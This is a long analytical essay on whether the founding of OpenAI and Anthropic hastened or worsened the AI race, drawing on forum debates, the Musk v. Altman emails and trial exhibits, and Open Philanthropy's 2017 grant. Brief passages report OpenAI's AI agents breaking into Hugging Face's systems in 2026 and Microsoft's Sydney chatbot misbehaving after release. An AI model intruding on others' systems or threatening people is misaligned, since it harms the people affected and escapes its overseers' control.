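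The prediction about money and recruits is much harder to score. Its condition now looks false, since the research that OpenAI and DeepMind were doing led to the general systems that the leading companies compete to improve. Some evidence suggests that the harm occurred anyway. Several prominent alignment researchers worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, and the careers organisation 80,000 Hours was still recommending jobs at Anthropic when *Anthropic's leading researchers acted as moderate accelerationists* appeared. But the laboratories also brought new people and money into safety research, and may have brought more than they took. Settling the matter would require knowing how much MIRI and FHI would have raised, and whom they would have hired, without OpenAI. The prediction is unproven, and the success of the race prediction is no reason to count this one as a success too.

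Hoffman wrote that he had found nobody in the AI risk community willing to defend OpenAI, as originally conceived, as their own opinion. Several readers then defended something close to it in the comments on his essay. One thought OpenAI might slightly shorten the time available for safety research, but would do more good by improving the culture of AI research. Another argued that openness could prevent a race, because people who suspect a rival of a secret breakthrough will start secret projects of their own. Someone who had worked at a machine learning start-up said that existing models struggled with fairly simple language tasks and needed constant engineering, so he and his colleagues couldn't see how such models would suddenly lead to superintelligence.

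Another reader doubted that OpenAI and DeepMind were the right pair to worry about, and expected the real race to be between secret projects of the American and Chinese governments. The reply was that even then, having fewer serious competitors would make a settlement easier to negotiate. This is another form of the 2013 paper's advice about merging, and it's probably the best argument in the thread for Hoffman's view, because it doesn't depend on OpenAI behaving badly.

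### The argument after GPT-3

In August 2020, after OpenAI had demonstrated GPT-3, LessWrong readers again discussed whether the laboratory was increasing the danger from AI. Critics now talked more about speed than about rivalry. One said that OpenAI seemed to be trying to reach human-level AI as fast as possible by a different route from DeepMind's, and so might make it arrive sooner. The same critic was impressed by OpenAI's cautious releases and its cap on investors' profits, and approved of much of its safety work, but warned that their overall opinion could easily change.

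Another reader asked what OpenAI was supposed to have made worse, and compared with what. If OpenAI disappeared, its researchers would still exist, and many would do similar work elsewhere. The original questioner accepted the point and proposed comparing the real world with one with the same researchers but no OpenAI. This is a harder test for critics than the one in Hoffman's essay, because it counts only the harm OpenAI added by bringing those researchers together.

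A third argument was that building large models early could be safer. If scaling up known methods is enough to produce very powerful AI, and everybody waits while computers get cheaper, some developer may later make the whole jump at once. If OpenAI takes smaller steps now, people can see what is coming. On this view, OpenAI might make AI arrive sooner and still lower the risk. The argument is plausible, but it depends on people using the warning, and a race gives them less time to do so.

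Criticism was harsher in October 2021. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had founded MIRI, wrote on Twitter that OpenAI's launch had done enormous harm, partly by damaging a "nascent spirit of cooperation" among people working on AI. In the discussion that followed, *How to think about and deal with OpenAI*, one participant gave more specific reasons. Thanks to OpenAI, the participant wrote, there were "two world-leading AGI labs, not one", which made coordination harder. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most things people can.) The participant added that more people now expected AI researchers to share everything they made, and that OpenAI had attracted investors and new competitors by making its methods for large language models public.

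This participant thought that more laboratories would probably have appeared anyway, and that somebody would eventually have discovered how well language models improve with size, but that OpenAI made this happen sooner. The participant conceded that founding OpenAI might not have been a mistake if a race was inevitable. The objection was mainly to having another competitor rather than to OpenAI's particular faults, and the participant thought it would have been about as bad if OpenAI had come first and Musk had then founded DeepMind.

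Others in the thread denied that OpenAI had done much harm. One reader had long regarded AI as an out-of-control race in which nobody knew all the competitors, and asked why announcing GPT-3 was a worse escalation than DeepMind's 2016 announcement of AlphaGo, its Go-playing program. Another pointed out that DeepMind had far more resources, so if it had built a model like GPT-3 first, and if scaling it up was enough to reach AGI, the world would have had less time between seeing the danger and facing it. One participant compared openness to the inspections in nuclear arms treaties between America and Russia, since each side could safely slow down if it could see what the other was doing. Someone replied that leading laboratories could share information with one another without making it public.

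By 2021, these critics were partly describing what had already happened, since GPT-3 existed and other developers had noticed it. The thread is good evidence of how people in the community understood OpenAI's effects before ChatGPT, but it deserves less credit as a forecast than an essay written in 2017.

### Anthropic, with OpenAI's example in view

Anthropic's backers had more evidence available than OpenAI's had. By May 2021 they could read the 2013 model and Hoffman's essay, and examine five years of OpenAI's behaviour, including its first commercial product. They also had reason to wonder whether Amodei would speed up a race, because his team had built GPT-3. OpenAI (2020) described GPT-3 as the most powerful language model to date when it announced on 29 December that he was leaving.

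Yet there are few clear objections from 2021 and 2022 that Anthropic would make the race worse, although critics who regretted that there were already two leading laboratories might have been expected to object to a third. In the October 2021 thread, five months after Anthropic announced its first large funding round, one participant named Anthropic and DeepMind as examples of laboratories that one might trust with GPT-3 even while withholding the model from the public.

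In 2022 OpenAI published its plan for alignment research. Rob Bensinger of MIRI then wrote, on behalf of Yudkowsky and their colleague Nate Soares, that the two disagreed with the plan but strongly supported OpenAI for having one and making it public. They asked Anthropic and DeepMind to do the same. This prominent challenge was fair to Anthropic, whose whole justification was safety, but it didn't predict that the company would speed up a race.

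The case for the objection was much stronger in 2021 than in 2017, but fewer people seem to have published it. There are several possible reasons. Anthropic was small, with about 40 staff when it announced its second funding round in 2022. It had no public product and had said it would focus on research. Many of the people most likely to criticise it had friends there, and some people with inside knowledge of the laboratories felt unable to criticise them in public.

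In early 2023, at least one critic publicly begged Anthropic not to release its language model, Claude. Anthropic released it that March. In *Anthropic's Core Views on AI Safety*, a discussion of the company's statement of its strategy, a commenter reported hearing from an employee that Anthropic wanted to be near the front in AI capabilities, so that its research would be relevant, but not in front, to avoid accelerating the race. The commenter thought this could be reasonable. But Claude seemed better than anything else available to the public when it came out, and the commenter was "quite scared" that OpenAI and Anthropic were speeding up progress through "local races" with each other.

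Connor Williams compared Anthropic directly with OpenAI in a comment written soon after GPT-4 appeared. He thought Anthropic's latest announcement read like one about capabilities research, and wrote of it, "We've already seen this route taken once". He had come to believe that political limits on AI were more likely to succeed than alignment research alone.

A year later Anthropic released Claude 3. The title of one discussion, *Anthropic announces new S.O.T.A. Claude 3* (S.O.T.A. stands for "state of the art"), shows how far the company had moved from the strategy the employee had described. One participant doubted that having safety-conscious people in charge would help, since they were "almost always forced to make the exact same decisions" as everyone else in order to stay in charge. The participant thought Anthropic could do much more for safety without leaving the race. A more sympathetic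 participant replied that a company that loudly called for a pause would have trouble attracting investors, and suggested that Anthropic hadn't yet settled its views on the matter.

These objections are useful, but they came late. Anthropic was already competing at the frontier by 2024, so complaining about it then was not a prediction. The remark about decisions is an exception because it also applies to the future, and Anthropic's later conduct tested it.

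### Anthropic's reply

Anthropic answered that it could not do the most important safety work from outside the race. In a 2023 statement, it argued that some dangers might appear only in the most capable systems and that some safety methods work only on large models, so a laboratory that studied smaller ones might solve the wrong problems. It also argued that being at the frontier would give it influence over other developers and governments.

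Its supporters could point to evidence of restraint. According to the same statement, Anthropic had trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. It released Claude only after the gap between Claude and public systems had narrowed. ChatGPT came out in the meantime, so Anthropic probably gave up a large commercial advantage by waiting, which a company that cared only about winning would be unlikely to do.

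They could also point to Anthropic's influence on other laboratories. In September 2023 Anthropic published a policy that tied its development of stronger models to stronger safeguards. OpenAI and Google DeepMind published comparable frameworks within about eight months. The timing suggests that Anthropic's example helped, though governments were pressing all three companies for such commitments at the same time.

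Supporters call this a race to the top. *Safety Conscious Researchers should leave Anthropic* suggests that it might work because a company that releases a dangerous model will look bad beside a visibly careful competitor and suffer for it. The post asks readers to imagine the outcry if a model threatened to murder a journalist. Something a little like that happened in early 2023 with Sydney, a chatbot that Microsoft built on GPT-4 and released in a hurry. The public reacted intensely, and Microsoft changed the system, but only after releasing it. Bad publicity therefore seems better at getting faults repaired than at keeping a faulty product off the market.

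The same post objects that Anthropic still has a company's incentives, and goes on to consider how to structure a more safety-conscious laboratory. Such a laboratory would add another competitor to solve a problem partly caused by adding competitors. Anthropic's founders had reasoned in much the same way when they left OpenAI, as had OpenAI's founders when they looked at DeepMind. Each group may have been right that it would be more careful than the existing laboratories. But if the number of laboratories is itself a cause of danger, a new laboratory that raises the average level of care also adds danger, and its founders are badly placed to judge how much.

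### Pledges and calls to slow down in 2026

The companies already knew that deployment could feed a race. *Comments on OpenAI's "Planning for AGI and beyond"* quotes Altman's plan, which listed "accelerating an unsafe race" among the possible downsides of releasing systems. He said OpenAI would significantly change its plans if the downsides came to outweigh the benefits. Anthropic had gone further and promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards.

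In February 2026 Anthropic withdrew that promise. Under its new policy it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). This closely resembles the 2013 model with public information, in which the leader's safety level is proportional to its lead. If *e* = 1, a leader that is ahead by 0.6 chooses a safety level of 0.6, and one that is ahead by 0.1 chooses 0.1. Anthropic's policy isn't a formula, and dropping the pledge doesn't mean that the company stopped taking other precautions. But a safety-minded laboratory had openly made its willingness to stop depend on how close its rivals were, which was the main danger described in both the theory and Hoffman's essay.

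It also supports one participant's prediction in the Claude 3 discussion that safety-conscious leaders would end up making the same decisions as everyone else. Anthropic could reply that if it paused alone while others caught up, the world would lose a careful leader and gain little time. That may well be true, but it would have been just as true when Anthropic made the promise.

By summer the idea of a joint pause had more support. In July 2026 OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident* reports a claim that two heads of leading laboratories privately favoured a pause. Its author guessed that they were Amodei and DeepMind's Demis Hassabis, with a 25% chance that it was Altman rather than Amodei. The author also recalled an argument from 2023 that the best time for a pause would come late, when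 AI was good enough to help with alignment research, and thought that time had arrived. The guess is weak evidence of what the two men wanted, but it shows that some observers still hoped safety-minded leaders would behave differently when it mattered.

*Import AI 468* (Clark, August 2026), written by a co-founder of Anthropic, covered a list of proposals for governing AI systems that do AI research. The proposals included extending America's lead, to give it more time to manage the risks, and keeping open the possibility of international cooperation. Both are sensible, but they are in tension, because other countries may speed up if America tries to extend its lead.

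Amodei then called for a slower pace in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September. He wanted independent evaluators inside the laboratories, industry coordination on the speed of progress, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to admitting the evaluators without waiting for anyone else. The news agency ANI reported that Altman agreed and promised that OpenAI would match the commitment, and that Musk wrote "Dario is right". A few days later, according to ETV Bharat, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta suggested that the industry as a whole did not need to slow down.

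Altman's promise is some of the better evidence for Anthropic's strategy. A frontier laboratory made a commitment that looked burdensome, and its main rival said it would do the same. An institute that only studied the risks could not have started that exchange. But the commitment was to admit evaluators, and coordination on speed was still only a proposal. The calls therefore show that safety-minded leaders can persuade one another to accept more scrutiny, but it remains unclear whether they can persuade anyone to give up a lead.

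### Did these laboratories cause the race?

Critics can easily show that companies raced, but to show that OpenAI or Anthropic made the race happen sooner or made it more dangerous, they also have to say what other developers would have done without them.

The evidence that OpenAI hastened the race is fairly strong, and most of it comes from the timing of other companies' decisions. *Anthropic's leading researchers acted as moderate accelerationists* quotes passages from Hao's book that describe these decisions. Google had invented the Transformer, the design on which GPT models depend. After OpenAI unveiled the GPT-3 service in June 2020, Jeff Dean, Google's head of research, urged his division to combine its computing power and train one giant model. Google's leaders didn't adopt the plan until ChatGPT alarmed them, and they later merged their two AI research groups to build Gemini. Meta's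 leaders also turned down their researchers' requests for more resources after GPT-3, which Zuckerberg came to regret. Large Chinese companies were interested but treated language models as one project among several, and they too changed course after ChatGPT.

DeepMind reacted earlier. Geoffrey Irving, who had moved there from OpenAI in October 2019, circulated a memo arguing for large language models, and GPT-3 led the laboratory to put more resources into them. So OpenAI influenced its first rival through both a former safety researcher and its products. Hoffman had expected publication to spread OpenAI's ideas, but hadn't mentioned people changing jobs.

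Hao concludes that nobody else, even in Silicon Valley, was ready to spend such sums on scaling before ChatGPT. She attributes OpenAI's willingness to its rich backers, its unusual ideas and Altman's skill at raising money. The post's author guesses that OpenAI brought a product like ChatGPT forward by at least a few years, but that estimate deserves some caution because the author says the post is not a balanced analysis. Researchers at Google and Meta already wanted to build much larger models in 2020, and one of those companies might have agreed within a year or two, particularly as computing power became cheaper. It seems safe to say that OpenAI hastened the race, but it is much less certain by how long.

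Safety-minded people had a large part in scaling up language models. Amodei wanted to train GPT-3 on all ten thousand processors in a new supercomputer that Microsoft was about to deliver, when researchers considered a few dozen a lot. Some colleagues preferred to scale up gradually. In January 2020, he and several other future founders of Anthropic published a paper on how performance improves with more data, computing power and model size, which the post regards as an invitation to competitors. Amodei had first become interested in language models partly for safety reasons, because he wanted a system that could hold a meaningful conversation about human values. Ilya Sutskever and other leaders also wanted to scale up, so OpenAI might have done so without him.

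The case against Anthropic is weaker, and the 2013 model helps to explain why. With *e* = 1, *µ* = 1 and nobody aware of anyone's capability, the risk of disaster is 1 − 1/*n*, where *n* is the number of teams. A second team therefore raises the risk by 50 percentage points, but a fifth raises it by only 5. By 2021 there were already several strong developers, so if the model is roughly right, founding Anthropic added much less risk than founding OpenAI. The same defence does not work for OpenAI, because most people saw one clear leader in 2015.

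Evidence on the other side comes from *Inside the Chaos at OpenAI* (2023), by Karen Hao and Charlie Warzel in The Atlantic. They reported that after rumours spread that Anthropic was developing a chatbot, OpenAI's leaders decided to launch one within weeks, which became ChatGPT. If the report is right, Anthropic helped to bring about the most important release of the race even while holding back its own model to avoid speeding things up, because OpenAI reacted to what it thought Anthropic might do.

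The effect on the date was probably small. OpenAI was preparing GPT-4, which it released less than four months after ChatGPT, and it would presumably have offered the public a chatbot soon anyway. But this is the clearest recorded case of a second careful laboratory making the first one hurry simply by being a credible competitor. Hoffman had argued that this could happen when he wrote about OpenAI's effect on DeepMind, four years before Anthropic existed.

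## What the decision-makers had read and how they answered

Alexander's argument, the best-known objection to OpenAI, reached the founders about three weeks after the launch. Their first written response has been public since 2024, and the Open Philanthropy Project gave its own view when it announced its grant in 2017. So the people making these bets had certainly heard the objection. But to answer it, and not just understand it, they had to give a reason for thinking it wrong or unimportant, or change the plan to deal with it.

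### The emails of 2 January 2016

On 2 January 2016, Musk received an email from someone who had noticed him, Altman and others from OpenAI praising open-source AI in interviews. The sender doubted that it would "magically solve the safety problem". He thought there were many good arguments that OpenAI's approach was dangerous and might even increase the risk to the world. He linked Alexander's essay, published sixteen days earlier, for some of the more obvious arguments. He also mentioned other important considerations without naming them, and asked for Musk's counter-arguments.

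Six minutes later Musk forwarded this to Altman, Sutskever and Greg Brockman, another co-founder. The whole thread is in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, an online compilation. Sutskever replied within the hour. He wrote that the essay was about a hard takeoff, and that if one happened and safe AI was harder to build than unsafe AI, open-sourcing everything would make it easy for someone unscrupulous with overwhelming amounts of hardware to build unsafe AI. He concluded that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI. He said the "Open" in the name meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science". He added in brackets that sharing everything was definitely the right strategy in the short term, and possibly the medium term, "for recruitment purposes". Musk answered "Yup" five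 minutes later.

Sutskever had clearly understood the essay, since his summary includes both conditions on which Alexander's argument depends, a fast takeoff and the extra difficulty of building AI safely. He changed the culprit slightly, though. Alexander worried about the most careless developer in the world, whereas Sutskever described one who also had a huge amount of hardware, which far fewer developers have.

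He also accepted the argument, but only for later, and his answer was incomplete. His one reason for staying open in the meantime was recruitment, which explains why openness was useful to OpenAI but not why it was safe. He also didn't say what would count as getting closer to AI, or who would decide when to become less open.

Sutskever came close to giving a better defence in another email seven weeks later. He told Musk that nobody could build AI yet because the field lacked key ideas, and that it was still doing pretty badly with language. If AI was that far off, early publications would do little harm, as Bostrom argued later that year. But in the same email Sutskever wrote that powerful ideas come from top people and that massive computing clusters matter less. If ideas were the scarce resource, publishing them gave away the most valuable thing OpenAI had, including to the well-equipped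 developer he had worried about in January.

Alexander's essay doesn't seem to have changed the founders' minds, because they had already planned to hold some things back before he wrote it. In June 2015 Altman proposed an ongoing conversation about which work to open-source. That October he suggested a safety board, initially made up of himself and Musk, to act as a "second key" for releasing anything dangerous. Altman therefore promised more openness in the December interview with Steven Levy than he had planned in private.

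The founders were soon willing to say some of this in public. In March 2016 a fact checker for Wired asked whether OpenAI was giving away all its research. Brockman drafted a reply saying that this was the best approach in the short term, but that it might later be better not to share a potentially dangerous technology immediately. Musk approved the wording, which didn't mention recruitment.

Brockman's draft also repeated the founders' original defence, that many AIs of about equal ability could keep any bad one in check. The founders knew Alexander had argued that this would fail in a hard takeoff, but they left his objection unanswered. Brockman did say that OpenAI didn't claim to have all the answers.

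### A warning from a competitor

The version of the thread published in 2024 had the name of the warning's sender blacked out, so for two years readers did not know who had sent it. The copy from the 2026 trial, reproduced in Internal Tech Emails' *Steve Jobs and hiring* (2026), is signed by Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind. Digitpatrox's *Google’s AI architect lived rent-free in Elon Musk’s head*, a repost of an article from The Verge, also identifies him from court documents.

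Hassabis ran DeepMind, the laboratory OpenAI's founders most wanted to compete with. On the day of the launch, Altman had told Musk about a report that DeepMind was about to make massive counteroffers to OpenAI's whole team "to try to kill it". Some months after the January email, Brockman told Musk that Google's policy staff wanted to talk because they feared OpenAI would persuade the public that closed AI was wrong. Google owned DeepMind, so Hassabis had a commercial reason to want people to be less enthusiastic about openness.

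The founders also distrusted Hassabis personally. Brockman testified that the first question he remembered Musk asking at an early dinner about AI was whether Hassabis was evil. In February 2016 Musk wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that its victory would be really bad news. Someone who believed that would have heard Hassabis's advice to share less as advice to let him win.

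His motives still have little bearing on whether the objection was right. He sent Musk a blogger's essay whose reasoning anyone could check, and said there was more to discuss. He also knew as much as almost anybody about how the technology was progressing, which is a reason to take him more seriously. Sutskever, to his credit, responded to the argument and ignored the sender. But when the name was missing, it was easy to read the thread as a warning from a disinterested friend, and people who cite it that way should now describe it differently.

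### Open Philanthropy's answer on openness

Open Philanthropy responded rather better to the objection about openness. It said it had disagreed with how OpenAI described the risks at its launch, especially the emphasis on distributing AI broadly. It thought broad distribution might reduce the risks but might also increase them, for example if institutions needed to keep some major breakthroughs secure to prevent misuse or accidents.

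OpenAI had since published material more consistent with keeping breakthroughs secure, and the foundation was "no longer aware of any clear disagreements". The foundation still expected the two organisations to start from different assumptions, and said it wouldn't be surprised by later disagreements. It considered the different assumptions an advantage, since they can lead to productive discussions between people who share values.

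This is a real answer, because the foundation understood the objection, was unsure whether it was right, and looked for evidence that OpenAI had changed its position. The private emails now suggest that the foundation read OpenAI correctly, since Sutskever and Musk had agreed more than a year earlier that the laboratory should eventually become less open. The answer's weakness is that OpenAI could change its position again. The foundation listed no conditions about publication and relied on its relationship with OpenAI, which Karnofsky visited about once a week, to deal with any later dispute.

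The grant page is also limited evidence of what the foundation thought. The person who investigated the grant reviewed the page but didn't write it, and OpenAI's staff also reviewed it before publication. Few funders would list their worst fears about a new partner in a text the partner would check. The foundation itself said it would be "prohibitively difficult" to communicate in full its reasons for the grant's size.

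### Whether anyone answered the racing objection

In the main text of its grant page, Open Philanthropy did not mention the objection that a second leading laboratory would make the first one hurry. It couldn't have replied to *OpenAI makes humanity less safe*, which came out a few weeks later. But FHI's 2013 race model was already available, and Open Philanthropy was funding FHI and wanted to help connect it with OpenAI.

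The omission matters because the foundation chose OpenAI for the features that worried critics of racing. It wanted close involvement with an industry organisation that employed top researchers, was advancing the state of the art, and was explicitly working toward AI powerful enough to transform society. It named OpenAI and DeepMind as the best fits. Such an organisation is a good place to have influence, but it is also the kind most likely to worry competitors.

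Suppose, with invented numbers, that a board seat lowers the chance of an AI disaster by 0.3 percentage points. If the grant also strengthens a competitor, raising that chance by 0.1 points, it is still worth making. If it raises the chance by 0.5 points, the grant does net harm even though the board seat works as hoped. Open Philanthropy argued at some length that the board seat was beneficial, but didn't discuss the risk of strengthening a competitor.

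Open Philanthropy thought general support for OpenAI would probably be beneficial even without the partnership, which implies that any harm from racing was smaller than the good OpenAI would do, but it gave no argument for this. It also said that OpenAI had significant other sources of money, which might suggest that the grant would hardly affect the laboratory's speed. That inference looks weaker now, because OpenAI (2024) stated that its nonprofit had raised less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors, although it had announced $1 billion in commitments. If those figures include Open Philanthropy's $30 million, the foundation supplied roughly a fifth of the donations.

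The foundation's plans for reviewing the grant have the same gap. It would ask whether the partnership had changed OpenAI's activities, whether OpenAI was still among the leading research groups, and whether the two still agreed about the risks. The answers would not show whether OpenAI had made DeepMind less careful, and staying among the leaders would count in the grant's favour. However, the foundation also planned to ask whether OpenAI was a significant positive force or was becoming one with the foundation's help, so it evidently did not take for granted that OpenAI was already doing good.

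The foundation's sources of advice may have made the racing objection easier to miss. It relied largely on its technical advisers, who included Amodei and Christiano of OpenAI, for the view that OpenAI and DeepMind were the leading candidates. Both knew the field well, but people who choose to work at a new laboratory have usually already decided that it should exist, so they are not the best people to ask about this objection. The foundation also talked to safety organisations and other AI laboratories, and some of them may have raised it.

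OpenAI's founders had thought about racing, though they mostly discussed how to win. In May 2015 Altman asked Musk whether humanity could be stopped from developing AI, and concluded "almost definitely not". If someone was going to build it anyway, he preferred that someone other than Google do it first. This reasoning addresses the objection that nobody should build AI, but not Hoffman's argument that a new competitor makes the existing leader more dangerous.

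The disagreement was partly about Google's lead. Altman testified in 2026 that he almost didn't start OpenAI because he thought Google was so far ahead (Gold and Delouya, 2026, *There was a ‘morale boost’ when Elon Musk left OpenAI*). Hoffman had counted that lead as a safeguard, but the founders considered it the main danger because they didn't trust Google to use it well. If they were right about Google, making the race closer might have been worth some loss of caution, though they would still have needed to estimate that loss.

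Brockman wanted to avoid a hostile race. In November 2015 he hoped OpenAI would enter the field as a neutral group that collaborated widely, and that people would start to talk about humanity winning instead of any one company. Three months later Musk told him they had to hire the best people in the world or "get whipped by Deepmind". In early 2018 Shivon Zilis, then on OpenAI's board, pleaded with Musk to find a way to slow Hassabis down, because she saw little chance of a good future otherwise. Musk doubted he could. By Hoffman's reasoning, OpenAI was meanwhile giving Hassabis a reason to speed up.

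### What the trial added

The 2026 trial produced many more internal documents, but few concern the objections that critics had published. Musk accused OpenAI of breaking its charitable promises, and the judge told the lawyers to keep to that. AP's *Worries about AI’s risks to humanity loom over the trial* (2026) quotes her as saying, "This is not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence." Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, testified that a "winner take all" struggle over AI was itself a threat to humanity. But he testified more than ten years after OpenAI's 2015 launch, as an expert whom Musk's side paid $5,000 an hour, so his testimony can't show what anyone knew at the time of the launch.

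The exhibits are much more useful on OpenAI's commercial turn. Field, in *All the evidence unveiled so far in Musk v. Altman*, a running list for The Verge, describes several early doubts about the nonprofit or its openness:

| Date | Who wrote | What they wrote |
|---|---|---|
| November 2015 | Musk, to Altman | An ordinary company with a parallel nonprofit would probably be better |
| December 2016 | Musk, to colleagues at Neuralink | Making OpenAI a nonprofit might have been the wrong move, because it had less sense of urgency |
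| July 2017 | Brockman, to Musk | OpenAI should be a research nonprofit until the end of 2017 and a for-profit from 2018 |
| September 2017 | Zilis, to Musk | Altman had said that Karnofsky was "irked by the move to for-profit" |
| January 2018 | Andrej Karpathy, an OpenAI co-founder then at Tesla, to Musk | If OpenAI couldn't compete, open research might make things worse by helping Google for free |

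In March 2017 outsiders had little reason to expect a for-profit OpenAI, but insiders had considerably more. Musk had suggested something like the eventual structure before the launch, and had doubts about the nonprofit three months before the grant. OpenAI also said in 2024 that its leaders had realised in early 2017 that they would need billions of dollars a year. It had a reason to say this, since it was defending the for-profit as a necessity, but Brockman's July 2017 email supports the claim fairly well. The commercial turn was more foreseeable to the people running OpenAI than to its critics or, probably, to its new funder. Open Philanthropy could have asked them, and perhaps did ask, how they expected to pay for their plans.

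Karnofsky's reaction is some of the best evidence that the board seat let the foundation make its views heard. By Zilis's account, he objected within about six months of the grant and may have offered more money if OpenAI stayed a nonprofit. Zilis was writing down what Altman told her Karnofsky had said. If the account is accurate, Karnofsky had noticed the danger and tried to address it. OpenAI still created its for-profit arm in 2019.

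Karpathy and Alexander both warned that openness would help the wrong people, but by different mechanisms. Karpathy expected Google to copy OpenAI's advances and apply them at scale, and feared that OpenAI would lose. He also thought a for-profit structure could bring in the necessary investment. A company could accept his argument, stop publishing and raise money from investors without becoming any safer, which is roughly what critics say OpenAI did.

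The sharpest internal objection was about control. In September 2017, during negotiations over a for-profit company, Brockman and Sutskever told Musk that his proposed structure gave him a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". They argued that everyone wanted to prevent Hassabis from becoming a dictator, so it made no sense to let Musk become one. Musk had said that he would have control at first but that this would change quickly, and that he would aim for a board of at least twelve knowledgeable people. They didn't believe he would give up control. He replied by threatening to stop funding OpenAI, and left the board the following year.

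In the same message the two men told Altman that they hadn't been able to fully trust his judgement and didn't understand why he wanted so much to be chief executive. They wrote this during an argument about titles, shares and votes, and were puzzled by his motives more than they were predicting anything, though the message seems prophetic now because Sutskever played a major part in the board's attempt to remove Altman in 2023. Altman answered that he remained enthusiastic about the nonprofit structure, but didn't explain why he wanted to be chief executive.

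### What the documents can prove

The January thread shows that four of OpenAI's leaders had seen the objection to openness and that at least one of them understood it well, so nobody can defend the founders by saying the argument was too obscure to find. The grant page shows much the same about Open Philanthropy.

Neither document shows that the harm was probable. Sutskever wrote about what would follow if a hard takeoff occurred, but didn't estimate how likely that was. Someone who put the chance at 2% could have written the same email as someone who put it at 60%. The first might reasonably have kept publishing for years, while the second should have wanted a firm plan for stopping. Musk replied "Yup", from which we can infer even less about what he believed.

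We also can't conclude from this that the founders were careless to go ahead. That depends on what else they knew and how hard they thought about it, and an hour of email on a holiday weekend is a poor record of either. Musk and Altman often moved important subjects to calls and meetings. They may have discussed Alexander's essay at length, or never mentioned it again. The published thread contains no reply to Hassabis, but Musk may have answered him separately.

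The way these emails became public is another reason for caution. Musk's lawsuit complained that OpenAI had become a "closed-source de facto subsidiary" of Microsoft, as Fortune (2024) reported. OpenAI responded by publishing the January exchange to show that Musk had always known it would not share everything. In arguing this, it quoted Sutskever's sentence about not sharing the science, but used an ellipsis to omit his remark that sharing helped with recruitment. The omitted words weaken OpenAI's case because they suggest that its openness was partly a way to attract staff.

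By the time of the trial, Musk wanted more than $130 billion to go back to OpenAI's nonprofit. Each side could obtain documents that the other would not have volunteered, so the court exhibits are more informative than the documents OpenAI chose to release. But the lawyers were looking for evidence about promises, money and control, and had little reason to look for a memo about whether OpenAI would make DeepMind less careful. The absence of such a memo from the exhibits is therefore weak evidence that nobody wrote one.

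## Later recollections and the dispute over the 2017 grant

Much of the argument over Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant relies on what people say years later about what they or others believed in 2017. That is weaker evidence than emails and grant pages written before anyone knew how the bet would turn out. The grant is a good case for comparing the two kinds of evidence, because a critic objected to it in writing within weeks and people were still arguing about it seven years later.

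### The price of a board seat

Some observers thought Open Philanthropy had got its seat on OpenAI's board cheaply, since its $30 million grant was only 3% of the $1 billion that OpenAI expected to have. Hoffman (2017) disagreed in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*. He reasoned that if OpenAI had given up a seat for a sum that hardly mattered to it, it must also have been getting something else, which he thought was Open Philanthropy's public support for OpenAI's claim to be a safety venture. In his view, Open Philanthropy was lending its reputation in exchange for the seat, and the donation was "simply a customary part of the ritual".

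Several readers found this too cynical. A blogger called Aceso Under Glass, who disclosed a friendship with someone who linked the two organisations, suggested that OpenAI would have given Karnofsky a seat for nothing because it valued his advice, and charged for it only to be able to turn others away. Hoffman thought most of this was probably true and fitted his own account. The blogger also suggested the money might be for a safety project that both sides had good reason to keep secret. Hoffman replied that anyone can claim to have secret plans, and that people kept attributing incompatible ones to Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy had said that the case for the grant depended on the partnership, which contradicted another possible explanation, that it simply wanted to spend $30 million on AI and nobody else could absorb the money.

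Hoffman noticed that most of these charitable explanations required someone to have misled the public. He argued that if people respond to every puzzling decision by inventing a story in which it makes sense, it becomes hard to hold anyone to common standards. He was right about that, but his own account of what OpenAI wanted was also a guess.

A reader called Kelsey made the most damaging point against Hoffman. Donors had pledged $1 billion to OpenAI, but she pointed out that it might have had much less than that in the bank, so the $30 million grant might be a large share of the money it could use. OpenAI's later figures for its donations suggest that she was right. Hoffman answered that in that case the grant would substantially enlarge an organisation that he thought increased the risk from AI, and that if the money didn't matter to OpenAI, the foundation was selling its endorsement.

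This made Hoffman's objection difficult to refute, but he did make one testable claim. A reader couldn't think of anyone who had concluded from the grant that OpenAI must be serious about safety. Hoffman replied that he was worried about people who would be deciding where to put their resources a year later. They would see OpenAI among the foundation's AI safety grants and take that as an endorsement. If the other safety groups the foundation funded had not spoken out about OpenAI's problems, newcomers would take their silence as a consensus.

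Some later evidence supports him. In a 2023 forum discussion, *What did AI Safety's specific funding of AGI R&D labs lead to?*, one participant called the grant quite likely the best Open Philanthropy had ever made. But the main downside they could imagine was that it had served as an implicit endorsement of OpenAI and led people from the community to work there. The participant guessed that these people had brought advanced AI forward by six months to three years, and that the money itself had made little difference.

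So a participant who admired the grant partly agreed with Hoffman about what its main downside probably was. Hoffman feared that OpenAI would draw support away from other safety work, while the participant was concerned that recruits had made OpenAI faster. The participant also thought that most of them would have worked there without the grant. Nobody in the discussion had data on why people took those jobs.

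### Fowler's charge

By May 2024 the argument had become much angrier. OpenAI's board had tried and failed to remove Altman, and people had learned that the company asked departing staff to sign agreements not to criticise it. Fowler argued in *Stephen Fowler's Shortform* on LessWrong that OpenAI was clearly putting capabilities ahead of safety, that this had been "the default outcome", and that decision-makers who face no consequences have no stake in getting things right. He concluded that nobody involved in recommending the grant should have any part in AI safety decisions again, naming Karnofsky and Christiano.

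A participant called Buck replied that the foundation had said it made the grant to gain influence over OpenAI's governance, so showing that OpenAI was bad wouldn't show that the grant was. Fowler then argued more specifically that the board's failure to remove Altman suggested the influence had been worth little, and that the grant had helped OpenAI look safe and had probably led people to work there. He added that the money might also have hastened dangerous AI. He estimated that $30 million could instead have paid for an organisation of MIRI's size for about ten years at its 2017 budget, or four at its 2020 budget.

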